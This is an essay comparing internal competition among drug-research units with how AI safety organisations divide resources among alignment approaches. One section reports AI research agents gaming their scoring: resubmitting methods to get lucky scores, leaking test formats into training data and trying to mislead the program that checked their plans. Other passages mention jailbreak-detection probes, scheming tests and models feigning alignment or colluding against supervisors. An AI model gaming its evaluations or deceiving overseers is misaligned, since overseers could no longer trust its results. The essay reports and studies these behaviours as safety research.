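- The company needs people to work harder at something they know how to do, more than it needs them to try something new.
- The teams lose little by keeping their results to themselves, and somebody makes sure that they don't all choose the same route.

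Drug discovery meets few of these conditions. Its results come late, its projects are hard to compare, and it depends on people trying things that will probably fail. A choice between two drugs that have finished Phase II comes much closer to meeting them, because managers have evidence from patients and the next trials are too expensive to run for every drug. This is a reason to guarantee discovery teams' budgets for several years and make their drugs compete for the large trials. Roche's shared standard for entering Phase III works similarly, since gRED or pRED can have a drug rejected there without automatically losing budget to the other unit.

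## What does competition between sibling units cost?

When sibling units compete for money, each has reasons to push weak drugs forward, keep its results to itself and lobby the people who set its budget. Even without a contest for funds, any company that splits its research into units will have some of the other problems that critics can blame on competition: duplicated equipment, rejected ideas and constant reorganisation.

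### Pushing weak drugs forward

If a unit has only one drug, its scientists have a strong reason to keep that drug in trials whatever the data show. Small biotechnology firms are in the same position. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) measured how they behave by following 235 cancer drugs that public companies began testing in people between 1990 and 2002. Of these, 139 came from mature companies, which had products on the market and many drugs in development. The other 96 came from early-stage firms, which had revenue of no more than $30 million a year and often just one drug in trials.

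The study starts from a simple model of the decision to begin Phase II. Let *p* be the chance that the trial succeeds, *X* the value of a success, *I* the cost of the trial, and *A* what the company could get for the compound if it stopped. Shareholders should want the trial if *pX* − *I* ≥ *A*. The managers also get a private benefit *b* from continuing, because they keep their jobs and their knowledge of the drug stays useful. They want the trial if *pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*.

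Suppose a success is worth $200 million, the trial costs $24 million and an abandoned compound is worth nothing. Shareholders should want the trial if the chance of success is at least 12%. If continuing is worth an extra $10 million to the managers, they will go ahead at 7%. At a mature company, senior managers choose among many drugs and have no special stake in any one of them, so this private benefit, *b*, should matter much less.

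| Outcome | Mature companies | All early-stage firms | Early-stage firms with at least $30 million in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Average share of Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase II drugs that moved to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The small firms advanced more drugs and got worse results. Worse compounds would explain the results but not why the firms advanced more drugs, because a firm with worse compounds and normal standards should advance fewer. Arora and colleagues also estimated that the later biotechs would start trials even when the chance of success was very low.

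Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that the small firms were gambling on bigger prizes. Their drugs were about as novel as those of mature companies, and the seven that reached the market had average third-year sales of $108 million, against $204 million for the mature companies' drugs. Danzon and colleagues had attributed a similar pattern to large firms' experience, which may make them better at running trials. Experience doesn't easily explain why the small firms with the most cash did worst, although the 3.2% in the table is one drug out of 31.

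Outside partners didn't solve the problem either. More than 60% of the small firms' drugs were part of an alliance at Phase I, and these drugs moved to Phase II about as often as the rest.

These comparisons are between companies, not sibling units, but they bear on GSK's DPUs. A DPU had three years of funding and sometimes only one or two projects, so it was more like a small firm with plenty of cash than a biotech about to run out of money. Having so few projects is enough to make a unit's scientists cling to a weak drug. Competition makes this worse if the unit's survival also depends on the drug's progress.

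### Failing projects in large companies

Mature companies do well in this comparison, but their own staff complain of the same fault. Gary Cupit, a vice-president at Novartis, admitted that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should", according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004). The magazine estimated that a drug in trials costs about $30,000 a day, or $11 million for that extra year.

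*Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) argues that behaviour, culture and organisation are bigger obstacles than technical difficulty. Dennis Lendrem gave an example in The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure*. In 1990 he went to a meeting at corporate headquarters about whether to apply to test a drug in people. The data weren't good, and he wanted either to drop the drug or to run another toxicity study. People who wanted to apply at once argued that the study would delay the application and might produce more bad data. The company also had a quota of applications to meet that year.

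Lendrem thinks companies made failure more expensive between 1990 and 2010 by trying to develop drugs faster. They ran tasks in parallel, which saves time on the few drugs that succeed. But if one task shows that a drug is no good, the company has already spent money on the others.

When the board counts how many drugs each unit has advanced, competition between units adds to pressures that exist even without it. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, a review of early clinical research, reports that project leaders earn rewards for speed, which pressures them to skip studies of how a drug works. *Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development of the Targeted Cancer Drug Sorafenib* describes repeated, unsuccessful attempts to use sorafenib against lung, breast and brain cancers, and suggests that demand from the clinic may be part of the reason.

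Peck and colleagues proposed a seven-step remedy. Companies should reward good decisions instead of good outcomes, and drop targets for advancing projects unless the targets also include a check on quality. They should calculate what else the money spent on weak projects could have funded, explain the new approach to investors, and tell staff what became of the drugs they handed over. That last step matters most at companies like GSK and Roche, where a research unit hands over its drug around proof of concept and may never learn why a drug failed.

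ipsvirus (2015), in *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?*, reposted the plan on a Chinese virology forum with a sceptical commentary. The commentary argues that a company following the plan would have missed some of the most successful drugs in history. The first animal model showed no effect from statins, Prozac failed its first Phase II trial, and the first proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid) to enter trials was too toxic. It adds that a company that picks correctly 5% of the time will go under and one that manages 10% will dominate the industry, so the difference between good and bad projects is subtle.

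Which side is right depends on how accurate the early tests are. Suppose 10 of 100 drugs would succeed, and a cheap test stops 80% of the bad drugs and 20% of the good ones. The company loses two good drugs and avoids 74 Phase II trials. At $23.5 million each, the average that Guedj and Scharfstein cite, it saves about $1.7 billion, or $870 million for each good drug lost. A second test that stops the same share of bad drugs but half the good ones saves only about $360 million for each good drug lost. A company whose good drugs are worth $500 million apiece at that stage should use the first test but not the second.

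A drug also needs a champion. *Establishing an environment in which rigorous scientific inquiry is practiced* points out that most drugs in development run into problems that could end their development, so their leaders have to be both champions and rigorous scientists. Staff at Lilly's Chorus unit tested drugs that other people had invented, so no one person had to be both.

AstraZeneca also encouraged its scientists to seek the truth about a drug instead of trying to advance it, but this was one part of what Scrip's *AstraZeneca's Pangalos On How He Turned Around R&D Productivity* calls a "root and branch reform".

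### Keeping results from siblings

A unit that learns that a target is dangerous could save its sibling a year of useless work by sharing the result, but if both units draw on the same fund, it would also be helping a rival. Tsai (2002), in *Social Structure of “Coopetition” Within a Multiunit Organization*, mapped the ties between units in one large company to study when they shared knowledge. Informal contact increased sharing among units that competed for market share, but not among units that competed for internal resources. Centralised control reduced sharing.

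The two kinds of rivalry probably differ because units that sell competing products can both gain customers from other companies, but they can't both get a larger share of a fixed budget. If Tsai's result holds for drug research, seminars and shared canteens won't be enough to get units to share what they know when they compete for funds.

Henderson and Cockburn found that drug research programmes benefit from related work in the same company. Rivalry could reduce that benefit, but they did not measure by how much. *Discourage Internal Competition*, a piece of management advice, links contests between departments to how little similar units share their best practices, but this is an observation without measurements. Separation can also block knowledge when units aren't competing. Scientists at Roche's gRED and pRED units hardly discussed their work for years, and Roche later had to make an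 exception to the separation for cancer drugs that might work best in combination.

GSK gave a unit credit when other units took up its molecules. This rewarded the unit for sharing successes, but the most useful thing it knew may have been a failure. A company could require every unit to record its failed experiments in a shared database before receiving more money, though a reluctant unit could still write a vague entry. Shared screening and toxicology groups may work better, because their staff see every unit's results and don't compete with the units.

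### Lobbying and sabotage

Economists use the term *influence activities* for the effort people put into swaying a decision in their own favour. Some of this effort is useful, because a funding board needs information and the unit heads have most of it. It becomes wasteful when the heads spend time making their work look better without telling the board anything new. A contest also gives units a reason to sabotage each other, since a unit can win by making its rival do worse.

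Suppose two unit heads compete for an extra $10 million. Each has a 50% chance of winning and cares only about the money that reaches their own research. Either can take senior scientists off experiments for a month to polish the unit's case. This costs $300,000 in lost work but raises the chance of winning to 55%, which is worth $500,000 to the unit. If both do this, each is back at 50%, and the company has lost $600,000 of research and is no closer to knowing which unit is better.

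If the prize were $4 million, five extra points would be worth only $200,000, and neither head would bother. Sabotage is harder to deter because it can cost almost nothing. A head who could gain the same five points by being slow to lend an instrument would still profit from doing so.

A company can reduce both problems by narrowing the gap between what winners and losers receive. It can also judge each unit against a standard set in advance, so that units gain less from a rival's bad year. With a fixed budget, though, one unit's money still comes from another's. Reviewers who follow the work throughout the year, as GSK's panel apparently did in Robin Carr's case, should be harder to impress with a good presentation. Putting expensive instruments under neutral control removes one opportunity for sabotage.

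It is unclear how common either problem is in drug companies. Lobbying leaves little trace in a company's accounts, and saboteurs have reason to hide what they do. Scharfstein and Stein's model of division heads who extract bigger budgets describes a related problem, but in conglomerates with unrelated businesses.

### Duplicated equipment and staff

Separate units buy their own instruments and hire their own specialists whether or not they compete. If six units each need a statistician for two days a week, a central department could do the work with three people. Six self-contained units would hire six, who would each have nothing to do for more than half the week.

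Roche's expected savings from its merger with Genentech and a survey of drug companies by DiMasi and colleagues both suggest that sharing can save a lot of money, but neither is based on a comparison of research units.

Competition can add to the duplication of equipment and staff. A unit head who doesn't trust a rival to lend a machine will buy one, and a head who fears the next review may keep idle staff to avoid looking weak. Central services solve part of this, as long as every unit can use them on equal terms. Chorus went further and bought most of its work from contractors, so it had few machines or staff to keep busy.

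### Rejecting other people's ideas

A unit head may turn down a sibling unit's idea because adopting it would make the sibling look good at the next review, and an outside firm's idea because it can make the unit's own chemists look unnecessary. GSK created the CEEDD partly so that people with no compounds of their own would judge compounds from outside firms.

Some suspicion of outside compounds is reasonable. A firm offering a drug for licence knows more about it than the buyer does, and may be offering it because it is poor. Economists call this a "lemons" problem. Studies disagree about whether licensed drugs do worse than in-house ones, and Arora and colleagues found no clear difference.

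If outside compounds are on average about as good as its own, a unit that always prefers its own is making a mistake, but one that asks for more data before it licenses an outside compound may not be. None of these studies can show how many good drugs companies turned down, because they cover only drugs that somebody licensed. A proper study would need to collect cases like the Exelixis compound that GSK refused and Bristol-Myers Squibb then took.

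GSK's immunology centre tried a simple remedy by counting successful alliances as its unit heads' own successes. The same approach could work between sibling units if the unit that invented something and the unit that adopted it both received full credit. But when a board ranks units against each other, extra credit for two of them lowers the others in the ranking, and they may start to resent cooperation.

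### The cost of reorganising

GSK changed how it ran research in 2001, 2008, 2011 and 2018. Suppose researchers lost six months of work after each change while they learned who their managers were and which projects would continue. If a new structure lasts three years, they have to be 20% more productive for the remaining two and a half years to make up the loss. If it lasts ten years, about 5% is enough. A company that expects to reorganise again soon therefore needs a much bigger improvement to justify reorganising now.

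Senior managers ordered these changes, and none resulted from a contest between units. However, a contest that closes, splits and enlarges units makes smaller reorganisations routine. Galunic and Eisenhardt's *The Evolution of Intracorporate Domains* describes a process of this kind in large technology companies. Divisions competed for new *charters*, the areas of business a division is responsible for. A division could also lose a charter for reasons other than failure, for example when its main business was growing so fast that it needed to give up a side business.

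The evidence from drug research is mostly staff complaints, such as the "change fatigue" at GSK, and managers' own admissions. A company can limit the damage by promising to keep a structure for a fixed period and by moving projects between existing teams before it creates new ones. It can also close units slowly, as HHMI did for academic laboratories by giving the scientists it dropped two years of funding.

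### Which costs come from competition?

| Cost | Main cause | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing weak drugs forward | Having few projects; rewards for progress make it worse | Measured in drug trials, but between companies |
| Withholding knowledge | Both separation and competition | Measured in one multiunit company; inferred for drug research |
| Lobbying and sabotage | Competition | Theory, with anecdotes about lobbying |
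| Duplicated equipment and staff | Separation | Drug companies' savings from size measured; waste between research units not measured |
| Rejecting ideas | Loyalty to one's own work; competition adds a motive | Success of licensed drugs measured; rejected drugs not counted |
| Repeated reorganisation | Decisions by senior managers; closing units adds to it | Accounts by staff and executives |

A company that guarantees its units' budgets removes most of their reason for lobbying and sabotage, at least until the guarantee runs out. It still pays for the duplicate equipment, and it may still have scientists who can't bear to stop work on their only drug.

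### The case for some competition

Rivalry continues after a formal contest ends. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Competition From the Inside Out* points out that departments always compete for budgets, and that research teams with different technical approaches compete to develop a company's next product. The article recommends managing this rivalry.

The consultancy Vantage Partners surveyed more than 150 companies. Its *Competition From the Inside Out* (2021) reports that companies that found internal competition harder to manage than external competition had 32% lower revenue growth over five years. The survey doesn't show that rivalry caused the slower growth. Slow growth leaves a company less money to share out, which is likely to cause more quarrels, and the consultancy had an interest in making the problem look serious.

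After writing *Strategies for managing internal competition* (2001), Julian Birkinshaw tried to work out when companies should expect such competition. *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm* (Birkinshaw and Lingblad, 2005) defines it as an overlap between the charters of two or more units, such as two product development groups trying to solve the same technical problem. In one form, called coexistence, the boundaries between units stay mostly fixed, and the overlap lasts because the units serve different parts of the market and the company gains from doing several kinds of work.

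Roche's Columvi and Lunsumio fit this description well, but neither gRED nor pRED had to take budget from the other to create its drug. Birkinshaw and Lingblad count overlapping work as competition even when no money is at stake, so their argument supports parallel research more clearly than GSK's contest for funds.

The cancer trials provide a better argument for real competition. The mature companies probably stopped more weak drugs because their managers could choose between drugs and didn't need to save any particular one. This is competition between drugs, and it works best when the scientists on a losing drug can join another project.

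Even useful overlap should end before the most expensive stage of development. If a success is worth $100 million and two independent teams each have a 20% chance, adding the second team raises the chance of at least one success from 20% to 36%, which is worth $16 million. That justifies spending $5 million on the second team's early tests but not $50 million on a large trial. The company should therefore announce at the start that it will choose between the teams before the large trial, and tell the scientists what they will work on if their drug is not chosen.

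## How do AI safety organisations now divide resources among rival approaches?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build some of the most capable AI systems, and each runs several lines of research on making them safe. None of them appears to publish how much money, staff or computing power each alignment approach gets, so outsiders know less about how they divide resources than about how GSK did, which told investors how many research units it had closed. Safety researchers need access to models and enough computing power to train and test them, and computing power can be as scarce as money.

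### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got this computing power. It received far less, from a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

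A fixed share would have protected the team from internal competition. With a quarterly budget, it had to compete for resources, though presumably more with the rest of the company than with a rival alignment approach. GSK's units, by contrast, had three years between reviews. Like Genentech's independence within Roche, the team's arrangement depended on the goodwill of the people who had promised it.

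### Safety teams at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, earlier in 2026 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*). In July it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader (*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

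The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded a third team, Preparedness, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the team still existed. OpenAI said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form one team.

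OpenAI must choose whether to group its safety researchers in one team or spread them among projects, as a drug company must with its chemists. Tom's Guide points out that safety researchers who work beside a model's developers can find problems earlier, while an independent team is better placed to resist the developers.

OpenAI's *Hello World*, a post introducing its alignment research blog, mentions dedicated alignment and safety teams but describes the research as the shared work of many teams. Its job advertisements are more specific. One is for people to train models to confess their shortcomings, and to study whether alignment methods still work as models become more capable. Another is for people to test OpenAI's models for covert actions and scheming, and to use the findings in training.

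The same person can work on more than one of these approaches. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work at OpenAI before it dismissed them in 2026. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Balesni worked on tests for misalignment, on its causes, and on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Korbak also worked on monitoring. If one approach had lost support, both could presumably have moved to another without leaving the company, whereas a scientist in a GSK unit depended on that unit's funding.

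It is unclear who now decides how much computing power each of OpenAI's alignment approaches gets.

### Anthropic's overlapping projects

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* covers many approaches. Recent posts describe AI agents that do alignment research, a method for finding requests that make a model behave out of character, and a study of whether teams of agents behave worse than single ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, write that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them, which forces a trade-off. It is unclear who at Anthropic makes the trade-off, or how.

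Anthropic sometimes supports parallel research. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that retrains models to reduce failures such as *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Five months later, another group published a study of agents that tackled sycophancy and nine other failures. Both projects were part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and there is no sign that either lost money to the other. But they were not fully independent, because Benton and two of the three researchers on the later study had all worked on the Weak-to-Strong project.

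### Outside organisations

Independent safety groups depend on AI companies for access to the newest models. METR, an AI safety non-profit, won "employee-like access" to Anthropic's systems in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, but Anthropic told its employees not to share some information, including the designs of its models. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, but METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. How METR divides its own staff among projects is not public knowledge.

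Money for outside research is easier to trace. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, gives projects between £50,000 and £1 million each, and some also get computing power. That is enough for about 27 of the largest grants or more than 500 of the smallest. To justify funding such work, OpenAI argues that the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions, and that companies have no advantage in many kinds of research. Applicants presumably compete for grants, as scientists did for appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Those who receive grants then do their research in parallel.

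### Why a Google DeepMind team cut back its main approach

It is unclear how Google DeepMind as a whole divides its safety budget, but its interpretability team explained in detail why it decided in 2025 to give work on *sparse autoencoders* a lower priority. In an earlier Google DeepMind progress report, the team had listed its two main goals as using sparse autoencoders on larger models and understanding them better.

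When a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list by combining a few patterns from a large stock. The patterns are called *latents*, and nobody chooses them in advance. Researchers hoped each latent would correspond to a concept people could understand, so that researchers could see which concepts a model was using.

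A *linear probe* is much simpler. Researchers label examples according to whether they have some property, such as harmful intent, and give each activation a weight so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The probe is trained to detect only the labelled property, while an autoencoder might reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two methods at detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's models. They used 4,046 prompts for training. Some harmful prompts contained *jailbreaks*, wording designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Some harmless ones looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that hadn't appeared in training.

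Autoencoders did worse on these new prompts. The team had expected them to do better, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental features of its training examples.

| Detector | Prompts similar to the training set | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activations | Perfect | Almost perfect (0.999 out of 1) |
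| One latent | Poor, even on the training set | Below the linear probe, though sometimes close after extra training |
| About 20 latents | Almost perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations | Almost the same as on the originals | About 0.04 to 0.05 lower than on the originals |

The scores measure how often a detector ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The last row suggests that the autoencoder discarded some information that a detector needs. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

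The autoencoders did help the team notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have done well by looking for question marks. The team removed this and other accidental differences from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. The test may therefore slightly understate how useful autoencoders are.

Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also cited known flaws in autoencoders, the shortage of convincing successes, and disappointing results elsewhere. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had seemed promising. This evidence was only partly independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov,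 Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later gave the decision more support. In an artificial test where the researchers knew the correct features, autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

After comparing two methods on the same test, the DeepMind team changed its own priorities. It kept autoencoders as a tool but turned to other questions, such as how two models differ and what happens inside models that deceive. There is no sign that its budget went to a rival team. It is unclear how many people changed projects or whether anyone above the team had to approve the change.

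The team had reasons to defend the approach because it had put a lot of work into its own autoencoders and released them. It may have found the change easier because its members could remain interpretability researchers, whereas the scientists working on Lilly's X32 had a single drug to save.

### Disagreement about what the tests showed

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had worked on similar questions at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten a linear probe on DeepMind's task. He thought the result was more informative about the limits of interpretability in general than about autoencoders. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a method justified by its usefulness should be useful for detecting harmful intent. Smith and colleagues partly agreed with Marks, admitting they were no longer sure that an ideal autoencoder should win.

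Two groups of experts saw the same scores but disagreed about which approach should lose support. In a pharmaceutical company, a failed Phase III trial would probably have settled such a dispute.

Marks had learned something similar in 2025 from an *auditing game* at Anthropic, an exercise in investigating a model. Autoencoders at first seemed to be among the best tools, but semantic search, which finds text by meaning instead of exact words, also proved effective. Marks concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised, and he took this as a sign that interpretability beats simpler methods less often than he had thought. The game tested the tools on a common task, but nothing suggests that anyone's funding depended on the result.

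### AI agents and human researchers on the same problems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents and people the same research problems. The paper's title is more cautious than the blog version's, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, because it limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

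The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks. For each, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a smaller model so that it failed less often. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent tried again.

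The score measured how far a method moved the model towards perfect performance:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one result is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They used a further test, hidden from the agents, to check whether the improvements went beyond the tests the agents were working on. The top-ranked method beat the original model on this test for all ten failures.

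For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues carried out each proposal and scored it the same way.

| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods scored | About 150 for each failure | 30 in total, or about four for each failure |
| Time allowed | Up to 48 hours | Up to eight hours |
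| Could improve a method after seeing its score | Yes | No |
| Cost per hour | About $4, excluding the training chips | $150 |

The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. On three of the failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, because the people submitted one version and could not improve it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If every method were equally good and the scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four would be only about one. Noise alone would therefore favour the agents. Chen and colleagues add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest alignment researchers,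 who might have more time and better resources.

Anthropic compares the agents' best result with the average human result. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the proposals of six human researchers closed 20% on average. It also says that the best agent method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best person closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

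### Sharing among the agents

The agents worked in parallel and were scored on the same test, but they did not compete for funds. Every method got the same amount of training. The agents could see each other's scores on a leaderboard and read and extend each other's code on a shared forum.

When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They had only one run of each kind, so the difference could be luck. The agents also tended to choose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Across the ten failures, the variety of the agents' ideas had no clear relationship with their scores.

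Starting with a human proposal didn't help either. The 30 runs that began with one had similar results to the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same human-written research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

These results are a hint that sharing can be worth more than independence when researchers get a score after every half-hour of training. An agent that copies a bad idea soon finds out, but a team working on a problem with no reliable score could copy other teams for years before discovering that they were all wrong.

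Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, even with no money at stake. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by luck. In others, agents copied the format of the tests into their training data or tried to mislead the program that checked their plans. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trained to care more about its score might cheat more effectively.

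Chen and colleagues suggest that people should build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine the best ones. This would leave people more time to work on failures that nobody can yet measure, which the researchers consider a poor fit for their agents. An organisation would still have to decide how to divide that time, without a leaderboard to guide it.

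## Would internal competition suit an organisation with rival alignment approaches?

Safety researchers have often argued for backing several alignment approaches at once. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions about advanced AI, such as whether it will be one unified agent or many separate modules. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes applying the idea within one company. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so Anthropic wanted research that would help whether existing methods nearly suffice or no method works. AE Studio's *The neglected approaches approach* argues for taking "many shots on goal" with unpopular ideas, in case the popular ones are not the best. Barron used the same phrase for the strategy that he thought had spread GSK's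 money too thinly.

These arguments support parallel research but don't settle whether the teams should compete for money. The evidence on that comes mostly from drug companies, academic biology and economic theory, so it applies to alignment only by analogy, and the analogy holds better for some conditions than for others.

### Is there an agreed measure of success?

A drug that fails in Phase III fails by a standard its inventors accepted beforehand. Alignment researchers can't run an equivalent trial, because they would have to put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it did. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers study substitutes instead, such as tests of honesty or weaker models trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge what the substitute reveals about the powerful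 system, and the paper argues that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.

The closest thing to a late-stage drug trial comes from Anthropic's experiment on *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. The score is the share of the strong model's possible improvement that the training achieves. Two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics, but only 0.47 on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, however, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they applied the method crudely.

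By contrast, the training methods that Chen and colleagues tested on ten alignment failures still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Success on a small model is therefore some evidence that a method will work on a larger one, but a funding board would have trouble telling which methods will keep working as models grow.

The board would also tend to err in favour of approaches that solve today's problems. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most dangerous situations might look like the safest ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, a contest judged on today's models would move money towards those approaches, and the judges would have no sign that anything was wrong.

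### Do results arrive within a funding cycle?

Alignment research produces early results much faster than drug research. A GSK unit that started on a new target might still have had no lead compound after three years, whereas an alignment team can test a method within days and repeat the test on each new model. Reviewers would therefore have plenty of results to assess each year.

A safety organisation may not learn which early signs were reliable until a dangerous system is already in use. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder failures will appear only when AI agents work for days at a time. Testing for those failures will take many long runs, so feedback could slow down on the problems where it matters most.

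A yearly contest would favour teams whose work can be scored within the year. The freedom that HHMI gave its biologists took four or five years to affect their output, and a theoretical approach to alignment could easily take as long to produce results.

### Do the approaches fail independently?

Two alignment teams with different names may depend on the same assumption. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model learning early in training to pretend to be aligned, or several AI systems colluding against the people supervising them. The table shows their judgement on five of the techniques.

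| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training makes well-rated behaviour more common | 5 of 7 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system does some or all of the rating, following written principles | 6 of 7 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 of 7 |
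| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a person picks the winner | 5 of 7, with one more unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 of 7 |

All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. An organisation with one team on each of these three approaches would therefore get much less than three times the protection of a single team. The only clear weakness that debate and representation engineering share is that a model may behave well in training but apply what it learned dangerously elsewhere.

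Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about what could go wrong but didn't measure how often it does. One condition might also matter more than the other six together. Their table would still help a research director choose approaches that differ, which matters whether or not the teams compete.

### Are the approaches substitutes or layers?

A patient with lymphoma might take either Columvi or Lunsumio, so Roche needed only one of them to work. An AI company can often apply several alignment methods to the same model and hope that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion. If they all have the same weakness, they fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

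This changes what a contest should reward. Suppose safeguard A misses 10% of a model's dangerous actions. Safeguard B misses 15%, including everything A misses. Safeguard C misses 30%, but its misses are unrelated to A's.

| Safeguards in use | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| A | 10% |
| A and B | 10% |
| A and C | 3% |

A board that ranked the three teams by their individual scores would close the team working on C, even though C is the only approach worth adding to A. The board could instead score each team by what it adds to the others, but then C's score would depend on A remaining in use, and C's researchers could lose their jobs because another team's project changed. Roche faced a version of this problem with cancer drugs that had to work in combination.

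Some approaches are alternatives to each other. Debate, as originally conceived, assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but AI companies now mostly develop the abilities first, so an organisation might have to choose between the two ways of training. Even then, Dung and Mai think it is useful to keep other methods in reserve, in case future models develop a problem that the current method can't handle.

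### Do the teams need each other's findings?

Anthropic divides its alignment work into research that develops new training methods and research that looks for their weaknesses, and compares the two to a blue team and a red team. The red team needs access to the blue team's unfinished work, and the blue team needs to hear what the red team finds. If they competed for the same budget, the blue team would have a reason to delay access. The red team would have a reason to exaggerate its findings, or at least a head of research might suspect it of doing so.

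The evidence that sharing matters is thin. Chen's AI agents did worse on sycophancy without their shared forum. They also did worse without a survey of earlier research, closing 20.7% of the gap to perfect performance instead of 29.4%, but each figure comes from a single run. For human teams, the best evidence is still Tsai's study of one large company and Henderson and Cockburn's records of drug research.

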